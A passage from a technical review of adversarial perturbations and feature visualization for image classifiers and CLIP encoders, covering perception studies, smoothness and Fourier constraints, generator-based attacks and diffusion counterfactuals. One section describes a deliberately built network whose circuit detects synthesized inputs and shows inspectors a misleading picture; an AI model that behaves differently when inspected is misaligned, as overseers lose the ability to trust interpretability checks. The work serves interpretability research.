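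The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and then chose between two classes such as cat and dog. In one condition, neither answer was right. For example, a participant might have to choose "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane that the attack had pushed toward "dog". People picked the attack's target more often than chance in all three groups of classes (pets, vegetables, and spiders and snakes). Image damage alone can't explain this, because it would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

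In another condition, participants could choose the correct answer. They made more mistakes on attacked images than on clean images or images with the same perturbation added upside down. Flipping the perturbation keeps its strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the photograph. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

So a perturbation computed from networks can carry information that human vision also uses, at least at a glance. As a preliminary illustration of where this information comes from, the experimenters attacked a cat photograph that already looked somewhat like a dog. The attacked image looked less like a dog when they used fewer networks or removed the retinal layer. This was a single example chosen to make the effect visible, but it suggests that the classifiers' shared features and the restriction on the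 search both contributed. The experimenters also noticed that many of the changes disrupted or strengthened edges and altered textures, rather than drawing a dog on top of a cat.

### Newer models

All of these experiments date from 2023 or earlier and attacked networks with a fixed list of labels. Many current systems instead use CLIP-style encoders, which learn to match images with captions, and universal attacks work on them too. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a universal patch for infrared images of people. In the paper's examples, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 gives "person" at least 96% probability before the attack, and afterwards its top answers are "zebra", "giraffe", "elephant" and "frisbee". The patch works across CLIP-style encoders that differ in size and training data.

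*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports that universal perturbations for CLIP encoders showed recognizable content, often structures like buildings. The attacks were untargeted, so the objective did not specify a class to imitate, and earlier untargeted perturbations had generally shown nothing meaningful. Perturbations for an encoder trained on satellite and aerial pictures looked like such pictures, so their appearance reflects something about the network's training data.

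Yet the CLIP encoders matched the building-like patterns to unrelated concepts, including cheese-related objects. With targeted perturbations, what people see generally agrees with the encoders' match. The untargeted perturbations had to work across many images and came out recognizable, but their appearance did not indicate what the encoders would match them to.

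## Restricting fine detail without a learned image model

Averaging over shifts and noise leaves fine texture in place if the classifier responds to it everywhere. A search can also restrict fine detail directly by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, making fine patterns slow to build up, or fixing how much fine detail the image contains. None of these methods requires a network trained to produce images. Most come from feature visualization, in which researchers synthesize an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron or class. The calculation is the same as in a targeted attack, but without a limit on the size of the perturbation, and it usually starts from plain grey or random noise instead of a photograph.

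### From no restriction to real photographs

*Feature Visualization* orders the methods from least to most restrictive. Unconstrained search comes first and returns noise. Penalties on fine detail come next, followed by the requirement that an image still activate the neuron after small shifts and rotations, and then by priors learned from data, such as image generators. In the most restrictive method, the researcher searches a dataset for the photographs that activate the neuron most, instead of synthesizing an image.

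Both realistic images and unconstrained ones can mislead people about what a neuron detects. Suppose a neuron responds to railway tracks. The photographs that activate it most will nearly all contain trains, so a person would probably call it a train detector. Optimizing pixels directly can separate the tracks from the trains, because adding a train doesn't increase the neuron's activation, but the result may look unlike any image the network receives in practice. Olah and colleagues warn that learned priors give the most photorealistic pictures but can make it unclear whether something in a picture came from the network or from the prior.

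Hand-made constraints are near the weak end of this range. A smoothness rule contains no information about dogs, so if a search restricted only by that rule returns a dog's face, the information must have come from the classifier. The rule may still have determined how large and smooth the face is, and what is missing from it.

### Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels

Total variation, which Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi brought into this field in 2015, adds up the differences between adjacent pixels:

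TV(x) = Σ ( |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)| + |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| )

The search then maximizes f(x) − λ · TV(x), where f is the classifier's score for the target and λ sets the strength of the total variation penalty. In a row of eight pixels, the sharp edge 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. A gradual ramp from 0 to 1 also has a total variation of 1, while the alternating pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 7. The penalty is therefore no larger for a sharp edge than for a gradual ramp, but it grows with every reversal, so it penalizes fur and stripes heavily along with noise.

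Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. Olah and colleagues explain that it amounts to penalizing the squared strength of each frequency, with larger penalties for higher frequencies. This penalizes a sharp edge more than a gradual change of the same size. A bilateral filter keeps more of the edges because it averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar value.

The objection of Ilyas and colleagues applies to all of these rules, since they suppress fine patterns whether or not the classifier uses them.

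Researchers still use total variation, usually with other restrictions. *Hypersolid* (2026), a paper on learning visual representations, uses it to reconstruct a photograph from a network's internal representation of it. The search starts with an image of 28 by 28 pixels and enlarges it in stages to 224 by 224, so the layout is set before the image has enough pixels for fine detail. It runs for 4,000 steps at each of five sizes, with random shifts of up to 32 pixels.

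### Changing the path instead of the goal

A penalty changes which image is best, while a reparameterization describes the same images with different variables, which changes how quickly the search moves in each direction.

Suppose a is the strength of some fine pattern and the classifier's score is −(a − 1)², which is highest at a = 1. Subtracting a penalty of a² moves the best value to 0.5, and a longer search doesn't change that. If we instead replace the penalty with the substitution a = 0.1z, so that the search adjusts z, the best value is still a = 1. But the gradient with respect to z is a tenth as large, and each change in z has a tenth of the effect on a, so each step moves a only a hundredth as far. The pattern is therefore almost absent after a short search and reaches full strength only after a long one.

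Fourier parameterization applies this to whole images. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a frequency (its number of cycles across the image), a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The search adjusts a list of wave coefficients z and builds the image as

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

where F⁻¹ adds up the waves and w gives each frequency a weight. One plain gradient step changes each wave by w² times its gradient. With weights of 1/f, a wave with ten cycles moves a hundredth as far as a wave with one cycle.

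Olah and colleagues chose weights that give all frequencies equal energy and separated the colour channels using correlations measured in the training photographs. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) also uses a Fourier parameterization and credits it with suppressing high-frequency noise, but its formula, x = F⁻¹(z), has no weights. Apart from an overall scale, the Fourier transform only rotates the space of images, so plain gradient ascent follows the same path with or without it. Any suppression must therefore come from weights or from an optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each coordinate separately.

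In a deep network, the route the search takes can also affect which image it ends at, because the score has many local peaks and the search climbs whichever one it approaches first. Olah and colleagues could not tell how much this mattered. Their searches kept improving as they added exponentially more steps, which suggests that ordinary gradient ascent was only slower than the weighted version. Yet with all other restrictions turned off, the weighted version still seemed to produce less high-frequency noise. In practice, every search stops after a limited number of steps, 2,560 in their case, so a pattern that builds up slowly enough is missing from the result even if nothing explicitly excludes it.

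### Adding up images of different sizes

Multi-resolution parameterization has a similar effect without waves. The search keeps several small images, enlarges them to full size and adds them up. Jonathan Whitaker explains in his software library *ImStack* that changing one pixel hardly affects an image, so searches over single pixels tend to be slow and noisy, whereas changing one number in a low-resolution layer affects a large area.

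Write the image as x = Σ R_r P_r, where P_r is the component of size r and R_r is the operation that enlarges it. If g is the gradient with respect to x, the gradient with respect to P_r is R_rᵀg, which adds up the entries of g that fall under each small pixel. A step of size α on every component therefore changes the image by

Δx = α Σ R_r R_rᵀ g

An image of four pixels in a row might have components of size 1, 2 and 4. The component of size 1 is a single number copied to all four pixels. If the gradient is +1 at every pixel, the gradient for that number is their sum, 4, so it contributes 4 to each pixel's step. The component of size 2 contributes 2 to each pixel and the full-size component contributes 1, so the step is seven times as large as in a search over pixels. If the gradient alternates between +1 and -1, the sums for the coarse components are zero and they contribute nothing.

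| Gradient | From size 1 | From size 2 | From size 4 | Total multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

So if a gradient's alternating pattern is three times as strong as its half-and-half pattern, the two come out equally strong in the image. The multipliers differ more for real pictures, which have two dimensions. For a 4 by 4 pixel picture, they are 21, 5 and 1.

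The alternating pattern still passes through at its original strength. The stack's full-size component can represent any image, so a fine pattern that the gradient reinforces at every step will accumulate. The stack also treats all fine patterns alike, whereas averaging over random shifts removes those fixed to the pixel grid and keeps those that move with the image.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

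Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used such a stack to generate pictures from CLIP models, which turn an image and a text into lists of numbers that should be similar if the text describes the image. They searched for an image whose numbers match those of a chosen text. Without constraints, this search typically produces noise that CLIP scores highly.

The components ranged from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels, and the search optimized the image for three CLIP models at once. Each of its 100 steps used 32 copies of the image, shifted by up to 56 pixels (a quarter of the width) and with random noise added. The method produced recognizable pictures without using an image generator or training any model. Fort and Whitaker conclude that models trained only to recognize images contain far more information about how to generate them than researchers had thought.

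In this method, the stack favours coarse patterns, the shifts and noise remove patterns that depend on an exact position or exact pixel values, and the three models cancel some of one another's quirks. Fort and Whitaker ran a three-way ablation, which leaves out parts of a method to find out what each contributes, but their evidence is mostly visual, so it doesn't quantify the stack's contribution. Some CLIP models worked badly in the method, which suggests that the constraints alone are not enough to produce readable pictures. Fort and Whitaker could not identify why those models worked badly, and they have no theory of why the method works when it does.

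Fort and Whitaker also report that their images have the spectrum of natural photographs, in which the power of a wave with f cycles falls roughly as 1/f². This is weaker evidence about CLIP than it seems, because the stack would produce a similar spectrum in one step even from a gradient with equal power at every frequency. Suppose the stack has a component at every size r from 1 to 224. A wave with f cycles needs at least two pixels per cycle, so only components of size 2f or more can contain it. Each of those multiplies the wave by about (224/r)². Adding these multipliers from r = 2f to r = 224 gives roughly 224²/(2f) when f is small. The wave's height therefore falls as 1/f, and its power, which is the square of its height, falls as 1/f².

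With only the sizes 1, 2, 4 and so on, the same sum gives a power of 1/f⁴, so the slope depends on which sizes the designer chooses. It also depends on the optimizer, and this calculation assumes plain gradient steps. Random waves with a natural spectrum look like clouds, so the recognizable shapes in the pictures still have to come from the CLIP models and the text.

### Pictures of words inside a vision-language model

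In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), Wybitul, Rando and colleagues used the method to study Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also accepts images. They fed the model a word such as "Jupiter", recorded its activations at one layer, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. They then searched for an image that produced similar activations at the same layer. If another model could recognize Jupiter in the resulting image, the word and the image must have had related representations at that layer.

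The image was plain grey plus a perturbation built from 23 components, ranging from 8 by 8 to 448 by 448 pixels. The search ran for 600 steps with random shifts and noise. At first, it also gave more weight to the middle of the image to encourage a single central object. This weighting is a further assumption about what pictures look like.

They tested more than 100 concepts at seven layers, with GPT-5 as the judge. When the question named the category, as in "What animal is in the image?", GPT-5 recognized more than 50% of the animals from layer 1, 70% of the seasons, 50% of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. It recognized almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer. The result for seasons is less impressive than it looks, because guessing among four seasons would be right 25% of the time. When the question didn't name the category, GPT-5 did reliably well only on animals,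 recognizing about 45% in layers 1 and 5.

Comparing layers helps separate the network's contribution from that of the constraints. With the category named, recognition of animals was about 40% at layer 10, near zero at layers 15 and 20, and about 25% at layer 25. All four layers used the same components, shifts, noise and step size. If the constraints alone were enough to produce a recognizable animal, one should have appeared at layer 15 too. The drop to near zero didn't occur in a second model, InternVL 3 8B.

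However, Wybitul and colleagues say that many of the images GPT-5 identified would be hard for a person to identify. Some contained the concept's written name or related words instead of a picture, and the paper doesn't report how many. A search that favours coarse shapes can evidently still produce lettering.

### Fixing the strength of each wave

The weights in a Fourier parameterization slow the growth of fine detail but don't limit it, and by 2023 this was no longer enough for many networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the method of Olah and colleagues to synthesize ten images for each of 1,000 classes from a vision transformer. On average, the images had much more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. The researchers did not find this in older networks such as VGG.

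Their alternative, MACO, sets the magnitude of every wave to its average over a large set of photographs such as ImageNet and lets the search change only the phases. The image therefore cannot contain more fine detail than the average photograph, however strongly the gradient pushes toward it. The choice rests on earlier experiments in which people recognized objects mainly by phase. Many waves whose phases line up at one place form an edge there, so the search can still produce outlines. MACO also averages over random crops, which cover about a quarter of the image, and over added noise.

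For each of three networks, Fel and colleagues synthesized 500 class images with MACO and 500 with the older Fourier method, then tested them on six other classifiers. The classifiers gave the intended label to 48–97% of the MACO images and 20–64% of the Fourier images, depending on the source network and the classifier. The MACO images were also closer to real photographs of the class in the networks' intermediate layers.

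Fixing the magnitudes is not enough by itself, because a search over the phases alone can still find unnatural images that the network scores very highly. In tests on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the class score was about 5 with the full MACO method and 11.7 without the crops and noise. The higher-scoring images looked less like photographs. The older Fourier method, also without crops and noise, reached 12.4, only slightly more than MACO.

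The most useful test measured whether the images helped people predict the classifier's behaviour. Participants saw synthesized images for a class, then two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy they thought would activate the class more. Among 174 participants, those who saw MACO images did significantly better than those who saw images from the older method. The older images gave no significant advantage over seeing no synthesized images.

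Fel and colleagues acknowledge that MACO may fail to show an accidental pattern that a network relies on, because it rules out images whose spectrum departs from that of natural photographs. An adversarial perturbation made mostly of fine detail is a clear example.

### Penalizing changes inside the classifier

The constraints so far act on the image. Elliott, Law and Russell (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, instead penalized changes in the classifier's own intermediate activations. Their attack starts from a photograph x and looks for an altered version x′ that minimizes

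(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖² + λ ‖x′ − x‖²

M is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative when the classifier predicts a different class. T is a negative target, set to −2 in most of the tests. C_l(x) is the list of activations at layer l, and the sum covers a chosen set of layers. The last term limits the change in pixels.

The reasoning is that a small change can grow as it passes through the network's layers, and an ordinary attack exploits the directions in which it grows fastest. The added term penalizes this growth, so the attack has to change the network's answer while disturbing the intermediate layers as little as possible. Elliott and colleagues found that this concentrated the perturbation on the object, and that including more layers concentrated it further.

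They measured this by turning each perturbation into a map of how much each pixel changed, blurring the map and drawing a box around its largest strong region. A box failed if it overlapped too little with the true one. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs with the network VGG19, the failure rate fell from 46% without the added term to 43% with it, and to 41% when they also multiplied the map by the input gradient. But they chose the layers using the first 1,000 images, so these results may slightly overstate how well the method works. In another test, a map succeeded if its strongest point lay on the object. The success rate rose from 81.2% to 85.1%, compared with 69.6% for always picking the centre.

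These results concern where the classifier is sensitive, and a perturbation can cover a butterfly in the image without looking like one. People also still could not see the perturbations in the photographs. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to the accumulation of many tiny changes that Goodfellow and colleagues described, which continues even when the change no longer grows from layer to layer.

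When the experimenters replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, the maps spread from the main object to other objects and textured areas and then largely disappeared. The localization therefore depends on what the network has learned. But the search uses the learned features in both the score under attack and the penalty, and the maps don't separate their effects.

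### How much each constraint takes from photographs

Total variation relies only on the assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, not on measurements of photographs. The multi-resolution stack is based on the assumption that coarse patterns matter more, and its list of sizes sets how much more. The Fourier weights and colour correlations of Olah and colleagues are a short summary of real photographs, and MACO uses a longer one, with an average magnitude for every frequency. All of these are the same for every class, so they can't explain why searches for "dog" and "car" return different shapes. The penalty of Elliott and colleagues draws on far more information because it uses intermediate features that the network learned from labelled photographs.

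A later method goes much closer to the dataset end of the range. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, take real photographs of the target class and record how strongly each feature in several layers responds across each image. The search then produces an image with a similar distribution of responses, plus a mild penalty on total variation. To compare methods, they asked a separate CLIP model to name the class in each image:

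| Network | Fourier method | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |

The MACO figures are far below those Fel and colleagues reported. The networks and judges were different, so the two sets are not directly comparable, but MACO's success doesn't carry over to every setting. In a study with 58 people, participants' own descriptions of the VITAL images were also much closer to the correct class than their descriptions of images from the other methods.

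For a class image, VITAL's basic search matches features found in photographs of the class rather than maximizing the class score. It does this whether or not the classifier uses those features to decide. If most photographs of a sheepdog include grass, the target includes grass too. Görgün and colleagues recognize this problem for individual neurons and reduce it by weighting each feature by its estimated relevance to the neuron. A readable VITAL image of a class shows that the network's layers retain enough information to depict that class, but not that the classifier's answer depends on what people see in the image.

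Weak constraints also don't guarantee that the network's answer depends on the recognizable content of the image. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) applied the method of Olah and colleagues to the classes of GoogLeNet and compared the activations from the synthesized images with those from photographs. In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the activations from photographs of a class differed from those of its synthesized image about as much as from those of photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore reached the same answer largely through different processing.

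Geirhos and colleagues also built a network in which the picture of what activates a unit can be unrelated to the unit's response to photographs. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthesized image. A unit in the circuit still responds to feathers in photographs but copies a different unit when the input is synthesized, so a search for what activates it can return a doughnut. With such circuits on every class, the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Although ordinary networks contain no circuit designed to deceive, the example shows that a weakly constrained search can produce a clear but misleading picture of how a network treats photographs.

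## Searching through the latent space of an image generator

An image generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, or code, into a realistic image. All the possible codes form its latent space, though researchers also use the term for the space of activations in its internal layers. An attacker can change the code instead of the pixels and let the generator redraw the image, which limits the search to images the generator can draw. The generator is a much stronger prior than a smoothness penalty or a natural spectrum, because it has learned from photographs what eyes, fur and wheels look like. The results are usually easier to recognize, but it is harder to tell how much of them comes from the classifier.

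### How a step in the code moves the image

Let G be the generator, z the code and x = G(z) the image. If g is the input gradient of the classifier's score at x, an unconstrained search moves the image along g. A search through codes goes through three operations:

1. Compute g at the current image.
2. Convert g into a gradient for the code, Jᵀg. Here J is the generator's Jacobian, a table of how much each pixel value changes per unit change in each number of the code.
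3. Change the code by αJᵀg, where α is the step size, and draw the image again.

For a small step, the image changes by J times the change in the code, so

Δx ≈ α J Jᵀ g

Multiplying by Jᵀ discards any part of the gradient that no small change to the code could produce. Multiplying by J then builds the step out of changes the generator can make.

The smallest example has an image of two pixels and a code of one number, with G(z) = (z, z). This generator can draw only images whose two pixels are equal. Its Jacobian is a column of two ones, so Jᵀg is the sum of the two gradient entries, and both pixels move by that sum. With α = 1, four different classifiers give these steps:

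| Input gradient | Change in the code | Change in the image |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −2) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (2.5, −2.5) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The first classifier's score rises when the first pixel gets brighter and the second gets darker. The second classifier responds equally to both pixels, and the third ignores the second pixel. All three produce the same tidy step, so the step doesn't reveal the classifier's gradient. The fourth classifier responds strongly to the difference between the pixels, but the search doesn't move.

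Suppose the first pixel stands for fur and the second for eyes, and the generator always draws the two together. A classifier with the gradient (1, 0) responds only to fur, but searching the latent space to increase its output also adds eyes to the picture.

The scores provide some of the information missing from the picture. The step (1, 1) raises the score by 1 for both (3, −2) and (0.5, 0.5). For (0.5, 0.5), no other step of that length would raise it more, but for (3, −2), an unconstrained step of the same length could raise it by about 5.1. A large gap like this indicates that the classifier responds to something the generator can't draw.

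Real generators discard far more of the gradient. For example, changing a latent code of 512 numbers can move an image of 150,528 values in at most 512 independent directions at a time. A gradient of pure noise would have only about 0.3% of its squared length in those directions.

The product JJᵀ also gives more weight to changes that the generator makes easily. If a unit change in one latent direction alters the image ten times as much as in another, and the gradient weights both image changes equally, the first change is a hundred times as large. The stack of enlarged images in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* follows the same formula, with fixed enlarging operations in place of J. But the stack can still produce any pattern because it includes a full-size layer, while a generator cannot produce most patterns.

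### Origins in feature visualization

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, introduced the method to show what activates a chosen neuron. Their generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations of a late layer in CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. It was trained against a second network that learned to distinguish its output from real photographs, which encouraged it to produce realistic images. They then searched for an input to the generator, called a code, whose image activated the neuron strongly, with a small penalty on large codes. They also clipped each number in the code to a range set by the activations that real photographs produce.

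They then tested whether the pictures reflected what activates the neuron or just what the generator tends to produce. They trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. To alter the photographs, they cut them into quarters and shuffled the quarters for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the images for the third. They used the same generator throughout. For the ordinary classes, the pictures often showed whole, sharp objects in realistic colours. For the altered classes, they showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail.

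So the whole objects, natural colours and sharp detail depended on the network, not only on the generator. The test is good evidence about these three properties, but it can't cover patterns the generator can't produce, because they would be missing from every picture.

The quality of the pictures depended heavily on the generator. They were best for CaffeNet, whose activations the generator had learned to invert, worse for GoogLeNet, and worst for ResNet-50, whose architecture is least like CaffeNet's. Nguyen and colleagues note that the depth of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 might also have hampered the search. The generator also drew the faces of people and animals poorly. The researchers chose their settings for image quality and found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a neuron and how recognizable it was.

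### Realistic images that the classifier gets wrong

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used a generator to attack a classifier. They defined an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that people and the classifier label differently, however far it is from an existing photograph. Their generator was a GAN, which is trained against a second network that learns to detect generated images, and it took a class label as well as a code. To make a 0 that the classifier would call a 7, they set the label to 0 and searched for a code that lowered a loss with three terms. The first term favored images that the classifier labeled 7. The second kept the code near a random starting point, so that different runs gave different images. The third penalized images that a helper classifier, trained along with the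 generator, did not recognize as a 0.

Five people labelled each image, and an attack counted as a success only if the majority chose the intended class. The attacks succeeded 84% to 91% of the time against classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers and faces that had been trained on adversarial examples. They also succeeded 88.8% of the time against a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to be fooled by small perturbations at most 5.8% of the time. The guarantee still holds because it covers only changes of up to 0.1 per pixel to existing images.

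People recognize the 0 in these images, but nothing they see explains the answer "7". A search can therefore stay among realistic images and still find errors as obscure as those caused by noise. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score, and Song and colleagues explain these errors by applying the same argument to the numbers in the code.

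Most of the errors were also specific to the attacked network. Five other digit classifiers, some trained to resist attacks, correctly labelled between 77.1% and 95.1% of the same images.

A generator makes perturbations readable only to the extent that it cannot produce unreadable ones. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) ran a gradient search in the latent space of an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and got only imperceptible adversarial changes. This is probably because an autoencoder has to reproduce almost any image faithfully, so it discards little of the gradient.

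### Readable patches from inside a generator

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) wanted to fool a classifier with features that a person could describe. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by changing activations inside BigGAN, a GAN that generates images of ImageNet classes, and by slightly changing BigGAN's input.

Three kinds of attack add the feature to an image. In a patch attack, BigGAN generates a square picture covering one sixteenth of a photograph. A region attack starts from an image that BigGAN generated and replaces a square block of activations in one layer, so the later layers regenerate the image around the insertion. A generalized patch attack begins with a region attack, finds the tenth of the pixels that changed most after some smoothing, cuts out that shape and pastes it onto other images. Region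 and generalized patch attacks were limited to one eighth of the latent layer or image. Patch attacks generally worked best.

All three attacks search for a latent change δ that minimizes

E[ L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + R(A(x, δ, t, l)) ]

Here C is the classifier, y is the target class, and L is large when C assigns y a low probability. A produces the attacked image from a source image x, a random transformation t and, for the two kinds of patch only, a random location l. E is the average over x, t and l, as in the adversarial patch of Brown and colleagues. R always includes a total variation penalty on fine detail.

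R can also include three disguise terms, which apply to the patch on its own:

- The first rewards a patch that BigGAN's discriminator, the network trained to spot fakes, accepts as real.
- The second rewards a patch that a separate classifier assigns confidently to some class.
- The third penalizes a patch that the separate classifier assigns to the target class.

The search does not fix in advance what the patch resembles. Its purpose is to show people which realistic features cause errors, and a patch that depicted the target would not do that. For the separate classifiers, Casper and colleagues used robust models, which are trained to resist small perturbations, because they found that these gave more interpretable results. So when they used the disguise terms, the prior included a robust classifier as well as a generator.

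### What the generator adds to a patch

An ablation compared seven versions of the patch attack. The full version used the generator and all the disguise terms, and the others left out one or more of these parts. The experimenters ran each version with random target classes until they had 250 patches that the attacked network did not assign to the target class when shown on their own. For each patch, they then averaged the network's confidence in the target class over 100 source images.

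The version that neither searched through the generator nor used the disguise terms was the pixel method of Brown and colleagues. It kept the total variation penalty and the random transformations, and its search started from a picture drawn by the generator. Yet its patches had finer patterns and less coherent objects than those from the generator, and they were the least effective of the seven versions at fooling the network. Some faintly resembled the starting picture. Another version differed from this one only in searching through the generator, so the comparison shows that the generator made the objects more coherent under the same smoothness penalty and transformations.

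One weakness of the comparison is that the experimenters judged the patches' appearance themselves, without a blind naming test. They also estimated realism by measuring how confidently a second network, Inception-v3, agreed with the label that the attacked network gave the patch when it was shown by itself. The full version and the version that left out only the discriminator term scored best. The patches' realism therefore depends on the disguise terms and the robust classifiers behind them as well as on the generator.

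As another baseline, the experimenters shrank photographs of the target class and used them as patches. The average confidence in the target was 0.0024, compared with 0.001 if confidence were spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A real picture of the target at that size thus has almost no effect, so a generated patch can't work by depicting the target the way a photograph would.

The object people see in a patch may also not be what causes the misclassification. For example, one patch designed to make the network classify photographs as "pufferfish" looked like a crane, and the network also classified it as a crane when given the patch at full size. Casper and colleagues could also make out colours and patterning like those of a pufferfish. They suggest that these may stand out more once the patch is shrunk to fit into a photograph, while the finer features of the crane fade.

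The best patches also worked in print. The experimenters made 100 new patches with all the disguise terms and printed the 10 with the highest average confidence. They photographed each one next to nine objects, such as a banana and a backpack, that the network labelled correctly without a patch. Over the 90 photographs, the average confidence in the target was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. The drop from the digital versions was less than half. These were the top tenth of the patches, so a typical one would probably do worse. The 90 results are not independent, because each patch appears in nine of them.

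### Checking a description with real objects

A readable patch suggests an explanation for the classifier's mistake, but the actual cause may be a pattern that no one noticed. Casper and colleagues therefore tested their explanations with natural objects, which would contain such a pattern only by chance. They chose a source class and a target class, generated several attacks without the disguise terms, and looked for features that resembled real objects. They then pasted photographs of those objects into photographs of the source class.

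Attacks that turned "bee" into "fly" contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. The classifier labelled one photograph "bee" with 55% confidence, but "fly" with 97% confidence after the experimenters pasted in a traffic light. The generated pictures had led to a correct and surprising prediction, so the description "traffic light" was diagnostic for at least this image.

Images of a typical fly, synthesized by ordinary feature visualization, gave little hint of traffic lights. They show what activates "fly" in general, whereas the attacks search for changes that make the classifier label a bee as a fly. Attacks on photographs of traffic lights also produced different features from attacks on photographs of bees. In another case, the attacks suggested that a blue object would make the classifier label an Indian elephant as an African one, and pasting one in worked there too.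 Synthesized images of a typical African elephant showed no extra blue.

The evidence is weaker on how often such predictions hold. For each pair of classes, Casper and colleagues pasted the object into 50 photographs and showed the 6 with the largest rise in confidence. They also tried up to 10 natural patches for every pair except one, for which they don't state a limit. The average confidence they report before and after pasting covers only those 6 photographs.

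To see how much this selection can matter, suppose that covering part of the bee with any irrelevant object made the classifier label 5% of bee photographs "fly". A single object would then succeed on six or more of 50 photographs about 4% of the time. With ten objects and independent results, at least one would do this well about 32% of the time. Testing objects that the attacks had not suggested would show the real rate, but the paper reports no such control. The bee photograph was also an easy case, because the classifier initially gave "bee" only 55% and because bees and flies are similar classes.

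The experiment therefore shows that generated features can lead people to real errors they would not have guessed, but it does not show how reliably they do so. Casper and colleagues called it a proof of concept and planned a stricter test in which they would plant flaws in a network.

### Diffusion models and borrowed gradients

Since 2022, many researchers have used diffusion models in place of GANs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. To edit a photograph, a researcher adds an intermediate amount of noise and has the model remove it, while the classifier's gradient pushes each step toward the target class. This preserves the overall layout while the model redraws the details. The aim is usually a counterfactual explanation, a version of the photograph with the smallest meaningful change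 that makes the classifier predict a different class.

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) applied this to ImageNet classifiers. It used a diffusion model trained without class labels, so that anything specific to the target class would have to come from the classifier. The method added noise to the original image up to the halfway point of the noise schedule and penalized differences from the original. Ordinary classifiers can't handle noisy images, so at each step the classifier received the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image.

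With a standard model, the edits changed the classifier's prediction but hardly changed the photographs. The realistic image generator was one of the strongest priors available, yet using it with a standard model's gradient still produced something close to an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

To fix this, Augustin and colleagues brought in a second classifier, a robust one, whose gradients look more like the target class to people. They moved the robust model's gradient to the nearest direction within 30° of the standard model's gradient and followed that. If the two gradients are more than 30° apart, the direction is

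u = cos(30°) · v + sin(30°) · p ≈ 0.87v + 0.5p

Here v is the direction of the standard model's gradient, and p is the direction of the part of the robust model's gradient perpendicular to v. The standard model's score still rises at 87% of the fastest possible rate. But p comes entirely from the robust model, and to a first approximation, moving along it doesn't change the standard model's score. The diffusion model probably removes much of the noisy v and keeps more of the coherent p, which would make the robust model's share of the visible change larger than it is in the formula.

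The images became readable, with lava in volcanoes and new roofs on churches. In a study with 20 participants, 62.0% of the images counted as showing a meaningful change, compared with 48.4% and 38.7% for two earlier methods. But the classifier in that comparison was robust and needed no second model, so the figures provide little evidence about standard models.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) measured the second model's contribution directly in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. They edited 300 photographs toward a similar class, such as cheetah toward leopard, and classified the results with other networks. One of the classifiers guiding the edits was an untrained AlexNet with random weights. Each range in the table covers the networks that classified the edited images.

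| Classifier guiding the edit | Its own answer is the target | Other trained networks answer the target | Its own answer, without the second model | Other networks, without the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 84% | 65–76% |
| ConvNeXt, a standard model | 95% | 28–54% | 83% | 1–20% |
| AlexNet with random weights | 0% | 14–23% | 0% | 0–4% |

When the untrained network guided the edits, the other networks still recognized the target class in 14% to 23% of images. An untrained network can't have supplied that content, and it nearly vanished when the experimenters removed the robust model. For ConvNeXt, too, most of the change that other networks recognized depended on the robust model.

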